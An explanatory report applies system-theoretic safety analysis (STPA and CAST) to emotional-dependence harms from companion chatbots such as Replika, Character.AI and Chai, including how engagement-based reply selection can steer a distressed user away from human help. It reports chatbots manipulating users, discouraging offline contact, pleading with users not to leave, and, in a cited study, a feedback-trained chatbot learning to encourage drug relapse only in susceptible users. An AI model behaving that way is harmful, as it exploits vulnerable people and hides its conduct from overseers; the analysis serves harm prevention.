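# System-theoretic analysis of emotional dependence harms from companion chatbots

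## Companion chatbots and the control-loop view of safety

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI product designed for an ongoing relationship with the user as a friend, partner or confidant. It runs on a large language model, the kind of text-generating software that powers ChatGPT, and usually has a name, a face, a personality and some memory of earlier conversations. Many people enjoy these products without trouble, but some come to depend on them, and a few have come to serious harm. System-theoretic safety analysis, a branch of engineering with roots in missile systems and aviation, is a way to work out how a service can do such harm even when its software runs as intended.

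Replika and Character.AI matter most here. Replika, made by Luka, gives each user one companion, which the user names and shapes and may keep for years. Character.AI hosts a huge number of characters, many written by other users, and a person can talk to dozens of them or return to the same one every night.

Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science concluded in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that lawmakers gain little by separating "AI companions" from general chatbots that people use for company, since both rest on the same technology and share many design features. It cited a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support had used a chatbot marketed for companionship. The two cases below involve dedicated companion products, but the same mechanism may also operate in general chatbots.

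### How many people use them

The answer depends heavily on the question. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February for the Pew Research Center. They found that 49% used chatbots at all, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Some 3% used Character.AI, which would be roughly eight million people. (JCOTS gives 14% for support and companionship together. That looks like 10 plus 4, which would count anyone who does both twice.)

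Younger people use chatbots for emotional support more than older people do. One in five US adults under 30 does so (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). Among teenagers aged 13 to 17, 16% had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Surveys with broader questions report much higher rates. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of US adult internet users had significant emotional or social interactions with AI, and about a third of those people considered the AI a friend. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion. Those who had were lonelier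 on average, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness led to chatbot use, chatbot use led to loneliness, or something else led to both. Some surveys of teenagers aged 13 to 17 report far higher rates. JCOTS cites one by the non-profit Common Sense Media in which 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions, and a 2025 British survey in which 79% had, though the "companion" those teenagers preferred was ChatGPT.

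### Attachment, heavy use and dependence

None of these numbers is a count of dependent users. From here on, emotional dependence means reliance on the chatbot for emotional stability that persists even when use does harm or the chatbot is unavailable. Two things that are more common are easy to mistake for it.

One is attachment, a bond with the chatbot. Elon University found that some users would be unhappy to lose access to their chatbots, but people feel the same about dogs, jobs and football clubs, and nobody thinks they need help for it. The other is heavy use, which describes only how much someone uses a chatbot. Gottfried and colleagues found that 4% of US adults use chatbots almost constantly, but their question covered every kind of chatbot and every purpose, so many of those people are presumably using them for work.

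A company can easily log how long someone spends with a companion chatbot, but it cannot log dependence in the same way. Someone who chats for an hour each evening, is fond of the companion, and is not bothered when the service goes down for a week is attached but not dependent. Someone who chats for only twenty minutes a day is dependent if they cannot settle without the companion and keep going back although the conversations leave them worse off.

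Published descriptions often conflate attachment with dependence. JCOTS describes emotional dependency as deep, sometimes obsessive attachment that results in grief, anxiety and distress if the chatbot's persona changes, but distress at a change could be ordinary attachment. Better evidence of dependence comes from a 2026 study, summarised by JCOTS, of 318 Reddit posts about Character.AI by self-identified teenagers. In these posts, use that began as emotional support or creative play could turn into obsessive use, withdrawal symptoms, lost sleep, falling grades and isolation. Since the posters selected themselves, the study shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

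### The two cases

In February 2023 Luka abruptly removed erotic roleplay from Replika. Users who had treated their companions as partners described them as cold or as strangers, and some reported grief.

Families of teenagers have sued Character.AI, alleging that its characters drew their children into intense relationships and contributed to deaths and other harm. According to JCOTS, a 14-year-old boy and a 13-year-old girl died by suicide after interacting with the service.

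Replika's users suffered when the company removed features, whereas the Character.AI complaints concern a companion that stayed available. Searching only for harmful messages would miss most of the Replika case. An analyst needs a method that treats providing something and withholding it as equally capable of causing harm.

### The control loop

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) as a general account of why accidents happen. It treats safety as a problem of controlling a system's behaviour, and its basic unit is the feedback loop.

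In a house with one thermostat, in the hall, the thermostat is the controller. Its control action is the signal that turns the boiler on or off, and the controlled process is the heating of the house. A thermometer supplies the feedback. The process model is a controller's representation of the state of the controlled process. For this thermostat, it is one stored number, the temperature in the hall.

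Suppose someone puts a lamp under the thermostat. The thermometer correctly measures the warm air, the thermostat correctly keeps the boiler off, and the bedrooms go cold. A technician who tested each part would find nothing to replace, because the problem is that the process model no longer matches the house.

Pilots, managers and regulators can be controllers too. Like machine controllers, they act on a model of the current situation that can be out of date. In a larger system, control loops are arranged in levels, so a controller at one level is the controlled process of the level above.

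### Accidents in which no part fails

Older safety methods mostly start from component failures. The analyst divides the system into components, estimates how often each one fails, and traces how those failures lead to an accident. This works well for valves and relays, but poorly when the danger comes from interactions between components that haven't failed.

Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook is the main practical guide to the method, give several examples. The Mars Polar Lander had sensors on its legs to detect touchdown, so that the software could shut off the descent engines. The sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, and the software shut the engines off 40 metres above the surface. On Washington state ferries, rental cars once would not start on arrival, even though the ferry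 and the cars' anti-theft devices had both worked as intended. The devices disabled any car that moved with its engine off.

A simpler example from the same handbook concerns a flight simulator whose brake pedals kept breaking, although the same parts hold up in real aircraft. The simulator's software did not reproduce the slight nose-down dip of an aircraft coming to a stop, so pilots pressed harder and longer than they needed to. Giving pilots the missing feedback was a better repair than installing stronger pedals, which would have treated only the symptom.

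Software makes this kind of accident more common. Leveson argued in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026) that software usually contributes to a loss by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a system where that behaviour is unsafe. A companion chatbot fits this description closely, since it is working as intended when it sends an affectionate reply late at night.

STAMP still accounts for broken parts, since a failed valve is one way control can be lost. But the analyst also asks which safety constraints the system must satisfy, and whether anyone or anything can enforce them.

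### STPA, before an accident

STAMP is a model of causation, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) gives analysts a procedure for applying it. STPA is a four-step hazard analysis for use before losses occur, ideally before the design is final. Leveson and Thomas teach the steps using the wheel brakes of an airliner.

In step one, the analysts set the purpose of the analysis by listing losses and hazards. Losses are harms to things that stakeholders value, which in this example are death or injury and damage to the aircraft. Hazards are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions, such as the aircraft coming too close to other objects on the ground. The handbook refines this hazard into narrower ones, such as too little deceleration on landing, or deceleration during takeoff after V1, the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the takeoff.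 Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the aircraft must not decelerate after V1 during takeoff."

"Brake failure", which beginners tend to list as a hazard, is a cause, and naming causes this early narrows the search. A hazard also has to be something the designers can control. The designers of a nuclear plant can control a release of radioactive material, but not the wind that carries it to a town.

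In step two, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each process, by which actions, and with what feedback. The flight crew is at the top, followed by the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU), a computer that can brake automatically, and then the wheel brakes. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. It helps to derive the feedback from each controller's responsibilities. If the BSCU must brake on landing, its process model must include whether the aircraft has landed, so it needs something like a switch that registers weight on the wheels. If a responsibility has no feedback to support it, the analyst can see that flaw in the diagram.

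In step three, analysts look for unsafe control actions (UCAs), where giving or withholding an action leads to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four ways an action can be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | Brake example |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The automatic brake gives no Brake command during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it |
| Provided | The automatic brake gives the Brake command during a normal takeoff |
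| Too early, too late or out of order | The Brake command comes too long after touchdown |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking stops before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed |

Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete. Braking too weakly, or more on one side than the other, falls under "provided". The last row applies only to actions that have a duration.

A well-formed unsafe control action (UCA) has five parts. In "the BSCU's automatic brake provides the Brake command during a normal takeoff", the source is the automatic brake, the type is "provides", the control action is the Brake command, and the context is a normal takeoff. The fifth part is a link to the hazard, which in this example is deceleration after V1.

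A description of an unsafe action must include the context that makes it unsafe. Engineers would not fit brakes if braking were always unsafe, and the same goes for warmth in a companion chatbot. The context must also be the actual state of the world. "Brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" mixes the unsafe action with one possible explanation of it, and "brakes, resulting in a collision" omits the context.

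An unsafe control action (UCA) stays on the list even when a safeguard exists. The crew may be able to switch off a misbehaving brake computer, but the handbook still lists the UCA because the crew may not do so in time. This reasoning deliberately assumes the worst case, so designers can use STPA to identify what to prevent, but not to estimate how likely it is.

Step four uses loss scenarios to explain the UCAs. For example, the automatic brake might do nothing after touchdown because the runway is wet, the wheels skim over the water without spinning up, and the BSCU's process model still shows the aircraft as airborne. Feedback can be wrong, late or misread, or the designers may never have provided it. In other scenarios, the command is correct but has no effect because of a wiring fault or a slow actuator.

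### CAST, after one

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) applies the same model to a loss that has already happened. Analysts use STPA to work forward from a design to the ways it could do harm, and CAST to work back from the harm up through the control structure, examining why the controls at each level did not prevent it.

Leveson illustrates it with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance when a chemical they used to warm it reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. An automatic protection system closed, as designed, to keep liquid out of the exhaust, but this also trapped the gas. The operators had meanwhile added heat to a reactor that was already too hot, which looks like simple human error.

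The operators had no training in startups, and their instruments did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Like the plant's designers, they believed that the chemical could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once confirmed this, but nobody had repeated them as the catalyst's composition changed over the years. Dutch regulators mostly checked that the company had the right procedures on paper.

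CAST does not look for a culprit. Lecture notes on system safety from MIT OpenCourseWare describe human error as a symptom and say that "blame is for the courts". The courts are involved with Character.AI, and a CAST analysis cannot settle who is liable. The analysis also depends on knowing why people made the decisions they did. Even at Moerdijk, where Leveson could draw on a thorough official investigation, she could only surmise some of management's reasons, and companion companies have published far less about theirs.

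Nobody appears to have published an STPA or CAST of the Replika or Character.AI case. The hazard lists and tables in the following sections are therefore an original application of the method to public evidence, and neither Leveson nor any official investigator has reviewed them.

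## Losses, hazards and who controls what in a companion service

An analyst can do the first two steps of STPA for companion services in general, before looking closely at Replika or Character.AI. Later sections use the labels introduced here.

### Four losses

The losses that Leveson and Thomas give as examples range from death to a failed mission to unhappy customers. For a companion service, the people with most at stake are the user and those around the user, and four losses cover most of what they could lose:

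- L-1: death or physical injury
- L-2: psychological injury
- L-3: loss of offline relationships, schooling or work
- L-4: loss of a relationship the user values

The list omits revenue and reputation, since companies rarely need a hazard analysis to remind them of those.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) also counted losses this broadly in *From Silos to Systems*, which adapted STPA for AI under the name PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They applied it to a model that warns Dutch doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm in Canada that sets insulin doses, and text-to-image tools that artists use for storyboards. They listed traditional losses, such as a baby's death; performance losses, such as wasted time; and what they call sociotechnical losses, such as a diabetic patient's loss of comfort and autonomy or an artist's loss of creativity. The case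 studies tested whether STPA's concepts fit AI systems, which they mostly did, but not whether the analysis prevents harm.

An engineer might question whether L-4 is a real loss when the relationship it protects is the one with the chatbot. The handbook's definition requires only that the user valued the companion that disappeared. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test, which counts people as harmed if they end up worse off overall than they would have been either without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one. Someone grieving for a deleted companion after years of good company may still be better off than if they had never had it. But they are worse off than if the company had handled the ending with care, so L-4 meets the test when the comparison is with a better design.

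Preventing L-3 can conflict with preventing L-4. A company that never withdraws a companion protects the user's relationship with it, but may also prolong the user's retreat from other people. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders rank losses, and most would put death first, but no general ranking settles a conflict between L-3 and L-4.

Rismani and colleagues advise analysts to draw losses from published taxonomies of harm, and Knox and colleagues have written one for companions. They begin with companions' traits, describing four in detail (relationships with no natural endpoint, vulnerability to the product being discontinued, high attachment anxiety, and a tendency to make users feel protective) and fourteen more briefly. They looked for traits in science fiction, among other places. They link the traits back to causes such as commercial incentives and forward to eleven fundamental harms,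 but these links are hypotheses for others to test.

Six of the eleven harms fit the list of losses above. Human death is L-1, and reduced emotional well-being is L-2 if it is severe enough. Poorer human relationships, weaker social belonging, less contact with the physical world and the drain on time and money mostly come under L-3. The list does not cover the other five, which are reduced autonomy, deception, injustice, unequal well-being, and a decline in the share of people's social influence that comes from other humans.

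Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to record what they exclude. The list above excludes loss of autonomy, and this is the exclusion most open to challenge. The list counts dependence only once it harms the user in some other way, but one could argue that dependence is itself a loss of autonomy, even for someone whose job, friendships and health are intact.

### Should safety engineers count psychological harm?

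A safety engineer of the 1980s would have found only L-1 familiar. The field has traditionally dealt with physical harm to people, property and, more recently, the environment. It has seldom considered people's mental states, and then mostly as possible causes of accidents, such as a crash by an overloaded pilot.

*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) argues that psychological harm from AI systems should count as a harm in its own right. Its main precedent is social media, where regulators found that their rules for static websites did little about depression, addiction or disordered eating, and began to treat such harms as safety matters. The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as physical or psychological.

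Critics object that "safety" will come to mean everything. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain workers who are laid off. Fearnley and colleagues share this worry about systemic harms, such as algorithmic discrimination or the erosion of democratic norms. Those harms are indirect, take years, and depend on politics and culture, so engineers have no good way to identify or evaluate the risk. Fearnley and colleagues would therefore include psychological harm in "safety" but exclude systemic harms.

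That boundary, applied strictly, excludes L-3 and L-4. Fearnley and colleagues assign social and economic harms to "ethical AI", a wider category than "safe AI", and a teenager who stops going to school has suffered a social harm. But their reasons for excluding systemic harms barely apply to that teenager, because the harm falls on one identifiable person within months and the school has a record of the absences. So there is a good case for keeping L-3, even by their own reasoning. L-4 is harder to measure, although it is easy to establish when a company changed a companion.

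L-2 poses a further difficulty because Fearnley and colleagues define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which includes passing frustration and sadness. They reject a stricter threshold, such as requiring a diagnosis, because it would not reflect what users experience. A risk assessment then separates acceptable from unacceptable risks by likelihood and severity.

STPA does not filter out unlikely losses, because analysts using it do not estimate likelihood. If L-2 covered any distress, every sad scene in a role-play would count as a loss. L-2 is therefore limited to "injury", meaning distress that is severe or lasting enough to disrupt someone's daily life or to need treatment, with or without a diagnosis. This definition will exclude some real suffering.

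Fearnley and colleagues show how an existing technique, the bow-tie diagram, might be applied to a chatbot producing toxic content. The analyst puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then adds controls between them. In this example, adversarial testing might prevent the toxic content, and limits on how much someone can use the chatbot might reduce the damage afterwards. The technique suits toxic messages because each one is an event. Dependence usually has no single moment to put in the middle, so a hazard list has to describe it as a state.

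### Four hazards and four constraints

Each hazard below comes with the losses it can lead to and the safety constraint formed by inverting the hazard. "Crisis" means the user is at risk of suicide or other serious harm, or is too distressed to cope.

| Hazard | Losses | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H-1: A user in crisis stays in a conversation that offers no route to human help | L-1, L-2 | SC-1: A conversation with a user in crisis must offer a route to human help |
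| H-2: Reliance on the companion grows while the user's offline support shrinks, and nothing in the service limits it | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-2: The service must limit the growth of reliance when a user's offline support is shrinking |
| H-3: A minor is in a sexual or romantic exchange | L-1, L-2, L-3 | SC-3: A minor must not be in a sexual or romantic exchange |
| H-4: The companion changes or ends abruptly for a user who depends on it | L-1, L-2, L-4 | SC-4: The companion must not change or end abruptly for a user who depends on it |

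Death or physical injury appears in every row because STPA analysts assume the worst surrounding conditions. It is not a forecast.

Leveson and Thomas call a state a hazard only if it can lead to a loss and is something to prevent. Their counterexample is "aircraft in flight", which can lead to a crash but is not a state to prevent, because aircraft are built to fly.

"User is attached" fails as a hazard for the same reason. Attachment can end in grief, but it is also what companion companies sell and what many users want. "User relies on the companion more each month" fails too, because a housebound person might do so and be happier. H-2 becomes a hazard only when the growing reliance coincides with shrinking support elsewhere and the service has nothing to limit it. H-3 easily qualifies, since no legitimate companion product needs to involve minors in sexual or romantic exchanges.

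The wording of H-1 is less secure because designers cannot control whether a user is in crisis or is losing friends. A strict analyst might therefore shorten it to "a conversation offers no route to human help". A company could then comply by putting a permanent helpline link in every chat, with the advantage that it would not need to recognise a crisis. The longer wording stays because a link that nobody in distress notices would also satisfy the shorter version.

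"Abruptly" is also vague, so SC-4 needs a placeholder for time. Leveson and Thomas use one in an early aircraft constraint, which requires deceleration within "TBD seconds" of landing, with the number to be filled in later. They also warn against writing a particular solution into a constraint. For example, a rule requiring 90 days' notice would draw attention away from how a companion leaves. Knox and colleagues recall the different endings of the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet of the 1990s. Neglected ones died, which upset the children who kept them, but some well-kept ones found a partner and moved out.

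Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for when prevention has failed. H-4 needs one because a bankrupt company may have no choice about shutting down. The constraint is that if a companion changes or ends abruptly, the service must find the users who are struggling and direct them to support.

The list of hazards is incomplete. Fearnley and colleagues describe a user who asked Google's Gemini a true-or-false question about households led by grandparents and received a stream of abuse, which ended with the chatbot telling the user to die. Such a reply could injure someone, but it falls under none of the four hazards unless the user was already in crisis. A full safety analysis of a chatbot would need a fifth hazard, while the four here concern emotional dependence and the people most exposed to it.

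### When the harm builds up slowly

H-2 is the most awkward of the four, and Tran (2025), in *Understanding unreflective habit formation on TikTok as a system safety problem*, ran into the same trouble. For this master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Tran interviewed 12 female university students in Vietnam and identified three losses from habitual TikTok use: time, the capacity to focus, and what the thesis calls identity rigidification, in which an online persona gradually takes over the offline one. (The interviews informed the list, but the evidence that these losses occur comes mainly from earlier literature.)

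Tran's thesis had difficulty defining a hazard for TikTok use because the damage, unlike that of an explosion, has no clear time or place. One evening on the app does no measurable damage, and neither does the next, but at some point the damage may become hard to undo, and nobody can identify the evening when that happened. Tran considered two solutions. Experts could set a threshold for each loss, and the analyst would treat crossing it as the accident. Alternatively, the analyst could treat every impulsive session as a small accident and try to prevent those sessions. Tran chose the second approach and identified 17 unsafe control actions, which the thesis traces to a development team guided by engagement figures.

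That choice would not work for companions, because it would treat every chat that someone starts out of boredom or loneliness as a hazard, and comforting bored and lonely people is what the product is for. H-2 therefore needs a threshold. A student might go from one hour a night with a companion to three, give up football and stop answering friends. That student is clearly in the state that H-2 describes, even if no single conversation contains anything objectionable. The threshold has to specify how much reliance, over how many weeks, and how much lost support count as a hazard. Until someone sets those values using evidence, two competent analysts could disagree about whether a given user is in danger.

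Another Delft thesis, *Mitigating Mental Health Misinformation on Instagram* (Zanon Brenck, 2025), defines a hazard too narrowly. It combines STPA with interviews of ten Brazilian adults and considers a single loss, a decline in users' mental well-being from repeated exposure to misleading or distressing content. One of its three hazards is that the recommendation algorithm prioritises engaging content regardless of accuracy. This hazard names a component, which Leveson and Thomas advise against, and the matching constraint forbids the algorithm to promote content that reliable health sources have not verified. Neither covers a user who finds the same bad advice by searching for it. Listing "the engagement reward is too strong" as a hazard in a companion analysis would be a similar mistake. The statement may well be true, but it describes a cause and so belongs in step four.

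### The control structure

In step two, the analyst works out who could enforce each constraint. The table lists the controllers in a generic companion service. The last column gives the feedback each controller needs to carry out its responsibility, though it may not receive all of it.

| Controller | Responsibility | Control actions | Feedback needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and app stores | Set minimum conditions for offering the service | Laws, fines, age ratings, removal from the store | Incident reports, complaints, audits |
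| Company management | Decide what the product is for and how much safety work it gets | Targets, budgets, content policy, launches and withdrawals | Reports of harm, as well as usage and revenue |
| Model training team | Shape how the chatbot replies | Training data, reward signals, model updates | Test results, including tests of long relationships |
| Moderation team | Keep characters and conversations within policy | Filters, warnings, crisis messages, removal of characters | Flagged messages, user reports, filter errors |
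| Character creators | Write characters that are safe to talk to | Personality, backstory, opening message | How the character affects the people who use it |
| Chatbot | Conduct the conversation within the limits set for it | Replies, offers of help, pauses and endings | The user's messages, plus signs of age, distress, dependence or isolation |
| User | Decide whether, when and how to use the service | Starting, steering, stopping, deleting | The replies, and the user's own mood, sleep and friendships |
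| Parents of a minor | Supervise the child's use | Permission, time limits, talking to the child | Which service, how much use, warning signs |

A diagram of the control structure would put the regulators at the top and the conversation at the bottom. Parents would appear above the child but to one side, because they have authority over the child but not over the chatbot. On a service like Replika, the user does much of the character creators' work. The structure describes functions, so one employee of a small company may perform three of them.

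Leveson and Thomas include a control arrow wherever somebody is supposed to be able to give an instruction, whether or not anyone follows it. Parents therefore stay in the diagram even if a 13-year-old lies about their age.

Unsafe instructions can come from near the top of the control structure. Knox and colleagues cite a report that Meta's internal rules explicitly allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. A filter that perfectly enforced such a policy would still have let H-3 occur. They also cite reports that xAI put a sexually explicit companion character in its Grok app while the iPhone version was rated for ages 12 and up. An age rating is one of the few control actions an app store has, and this one would have misled parents who relied on it.

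Two controllers can also give conflicting instructions. For example, the training team might teach the model to encourage offline friendships, while a character creator writes a jealous boyfriend who resents them. Neither may know about the other's instructions. Rismani and colleagues found similar gaps in their case studies, where the people who trained a model often had no feedback link to the people who had assembled its data.

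They also explain why testing the parts separately would miss such problems. The sepsis model could perform acceptably in an accuracy audit, and a baby could still die because a doctor misread or overtrusted an alert. In a companion service, the model and the filter could each pass their tests while H-2 developed over six months, since neither test covers the user's life outside the app.

Zanon Brenck's diagram showed a different kind of gap, with no direct line of control or feedback between Instagram and Brazil's health authorities. The companion structure above has a similar gap. SC-1 requires a route to human help, but the table includes no clinicians or crisis counsellors. The route has to lead outside the system, to a helpline or health service that the company does not run, and somebody there has to answer for it to be useful.

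### Does the user control the chatbot?

The table lists the chatbot before the user, but that order is debatable. Users seem to be in charge because they open the app, choose the character, steer the story and can delete the whole thing, while the chatbot's replies seem to be just feedback.

Leveson and Thomas say that control involves making decisions to achieve a goal. A controller usually has some authority over what it controls, and often has better information. Being able to provoke a response is not enough. For example, pilots who declare an emergency can make air traffic control respond, but they do not control it. By that standard, a companion chatbot that sends "I'll be lonely without you" is only influencing the user, and many people would add that a language model has no goals.

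A chatbot can be a controller even if it has no purposes of its own. An aircraft's automatic brake has none, but it is a controller because its designers gave it a goal and the means to pursue it. Whether a chatbot's message is a control action therefore depends on the goal the company gave the chatbot. If the company rewarded the model in training for keeping people talking, then "please don't go" is a control action, because it serves the company's goal for the user's behaviour. If the model had merely picked up the same words from romantic fiction, they would be influence. Someone reading the transcript could not tell which it was.

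Earlier analysts have modelled users in different ways. Zanon Brenck treats Instagram's users as controllers because they choose what to like, share and report. Tran calls TikTok's users "passive controllers", who act only within limits the development team has built, and treats their habits and attention as the controlled process. Rismani and colleagues let the roles change with the setting. A sepsis alert is advice when doctors can ignore it, but becomes a controller when the hospital requires them to act on it.

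A user's relationship with a companion can shift in the same way, but no one announces the change as a hospital would in a memo. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who described guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting or neglecting the account, and reports of companions that described themselves as hurt or fearful at the prospect. Those users still had the authority to leave, but it had become harder to use.

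The user and the chatbot are therefore best modeled as parallel controllers of one process, which includes both the conversation and the reliance that builds up through it. Leveson and Thomas warn that two controllers in parallel may each make assumptions about what the other will do. The user may assume that the app would step in if something were wrong, while the company may assume that an adult who wanted to stop would do so.

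This arrangement is still a simplification. Rismani and colleagues concede that a scheme of control and feedback handles social influence poorly, which is most of what happens between friends. A mistake here is less serious than it might seem, though. If an analyst labels the chatbot's plea as feedback when it is really a control action, they will miss it in step three but should find the same scenario in step four, when they look for faulty feedback.

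How far a constraint can depend on the user matters more. Knox and colleagues distinguish between serving what people want now and serving what they want for themselves, and give the example of handing a cigarette to a smoker who is trying to quit. A dependent user at one in the morning may be in the same position, able to close the app but less likely to do it than anyone else. SC-1 and SC-2 apply to people in crisis and people whose other support is falling away, so a design that relies on those users to stop by themselves is weakest when it is most needed. A child may have a parent who can step in. The table lists no equivalent for an adult who lives alone, so the company and whoever regulates it are left to enforce both constraints.

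## How optimising for engagement feeds dependence

For an adult who lives alone, the company is largely responsible for enforcing SC-2, the limit on growing reliance. But the company may also be choosing the chatbot's replies with an engagement reward, which pushes reliance up. This is a training or selection signal that scores replies by how much they keep users talking or returning. Outsiders can seldom see one at work, but Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, published its method and results in 2023.

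### How Chai chose its replies

People on Chai talk to characters who act as friends, mentors or figures from fiction. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the system behind them. The underlying chatbot was GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards. The developers had trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue made it bland.

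Chai Research used its customers' behaviour to learn which replies people found engaging. It argued in a blog post that paying annotators to rank replies would be expensive and inaccurate, since engagement is harder to judge than correctness. The app was sending 70 million replies a day. Each day users asked it to regenerate about 14 million of them, edited 2.1 million, gave star ratings to 700,000, and ended about 6 million conversations.

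For the simplest label, the developers picked a number K, marked the last K replies in a conversation 0 for "not engaging", and marked every earlier reply 1. A typical conversation had 11 replies, so with K set to 2, the first nine would count as engaging and the last two would not. For a separate label, they marked a reply 0 if the user pressed the retry button.

The developers then trained a reward model, a second, smaller language model, to predict these labels. It reads the last 256 tokens of the conversation, roughly 200 words, and estimates the probability that a reply is engaging.

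When a user writes something, the chatbot drafts N candidate replies, usually four. The reward model scores them all, and the app sends the winner:

r* = argmax R(r), for r in {r₁, r₂, …, r_N}

R(r) is the score of reply r, and "argmax" picks the candidate with the highest score. The underlying chatbot does not change. Drafting 16 candidates lengthened conversations further, but it also required more computing, and each extra second of delay in replying shortened conversations by about 3%.

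Irvine and colleagues ran A/B tests in which only some users got the reward model. Conversations with the reward model were up to 70% longer. Retention, the share of new users still active on day 30, rose by more than 30% in groups of at least 10,000 users. These two figures come from different tests, and the 30-day test, which compared three versions of the reward model with the plain chatbot, complicates the idea that longer conversations lead to higher retention.

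| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not press retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. Optimising to avoid retries improved it much more. Since people mostly press retry when a reply is bad, some users probably came back because the writing had improved, which is how any entertainment business hopes to keep its customers.

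However, the labels do not distinguish good endings from bad ones. The last replies score 0 whether the user gets bored and leaves or feels better and goes to bed. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, but not loneliness, distress or dependence. In any case, a reward model that reads 200 words and predicts the next message or two could not detect reliance that builds up over six months.

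### A reply that loses

Suppose a woman writes to her companion chatbot at one in the morning, unable to cope after an argument with her mother. She has mentioned a sister who lives nearby. The chatbot drafts four replies, and the reward model estimates the chance that she will send at least two more messages after each. The replies and scores are invented.

| Candidate reply | Score |
|---|---|
| "That sounds awful. Is your sister still up? Ring her, and tell me tomorrow how it went." | 0.35 |
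| "I'm sorry. Try to get some sleep." | 0.30 |
| "I'm here. What did she say, exactly?" | 0.85 |
| "She doesn't see you the way I do." | 0.80 |

The app sends the third reply, and the woman keeps typing. The reward model's prediction that the first reply, which suggested ringing her sister, would produce less engagement may well be accurate, because someone who rings her sister stops using the app. Choosing replies by predicted engagement therefore steers her away from the call, even though nobody at the company decided that it should.

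The unsafe control action is that the reply selector provides a reply that prolongs the conversation, with no route to human help, when the user is in crisis. This leads to hazard H-1. The selector's process model contains only one number, the chance of more messages.

Choosing the highest-scoring of four drafts can almost eliminate a kind of reply that the chatbot often writes. Suppose a quarter of its drafts in such a situation mention the sister, and the reward model always scores these below the others. Without the reward model, the woman would have a one in four chance of getting such a reply. With it, she gets one only if all four drafts mention the sister, which happens once in 256 times. A safety team that tested the chatbot without the reward model would conclude that it often suggests calling a relative, even though users would rarely see that suggestion.

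### A small model of the loop

H-2 describes something that accumulates, since one lost phone call does not make anyone dependent. Two equations illustrate how it could accumulate, using numbers that do not come from data.

D(t+1) = (1 − r)D(t) + bE(t)

E(t) = E₀ + gD(t)

D is the user's dependence in week t, in arbitrary units, and E is their use of the companion, in hours a day. Each week, a share r of the dependence fades, while each daily hour of use adds b units. Without any dependence, the person would use the companion for E₀ hours a day, and each unit of dependence adds g hours to that. Dependence and use therefore increase each other.

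Dependence levels off only if bg is less than r, so that it fades faster than the loop reinforces it. Its steady level is then bE₀/(r − bg). The table uses r = 0.2, b = 0.1 and E₀ = 1, with each user starting at zero dependence.

| g | Dependence after 4 weeks | After a year | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.37 | 1.86 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 5.20 | No limit |

Raising g by half doubles the level at which dependence settles, and at g = 2 dependence never settles. By the end of the year, the third user is chatting for more than eleven hours a day. The model is linear, so it doesn't account for real people running out of hours, getting bored or meeting someone.

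The equations distinguish two meanings of "engaging". Better stories or funnier characters raise E₀, and if E₀ goes up by half, so does the final level of dependence. Making it harder for already dependent people to leave raises g, and the same increase in g does more damage. Losing friends might lower r, since there would be less to draw the person away. If r falls from 0.2 to 0.15 while g stays at 1, the final level doubles.

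The three users are also almost indistinguishable after four weeks, which is the length of the best-known trials.

### Training on users' approval

Chai's selector could only pick from replies the chatbot was already producing. A company can go further by training the chatbot itself on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of such training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, so no real person was at risk.

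In one set of conversations, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as go back to drugs. Some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was giving that encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users susceptible in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Some descriptions portrayed the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without that hint.

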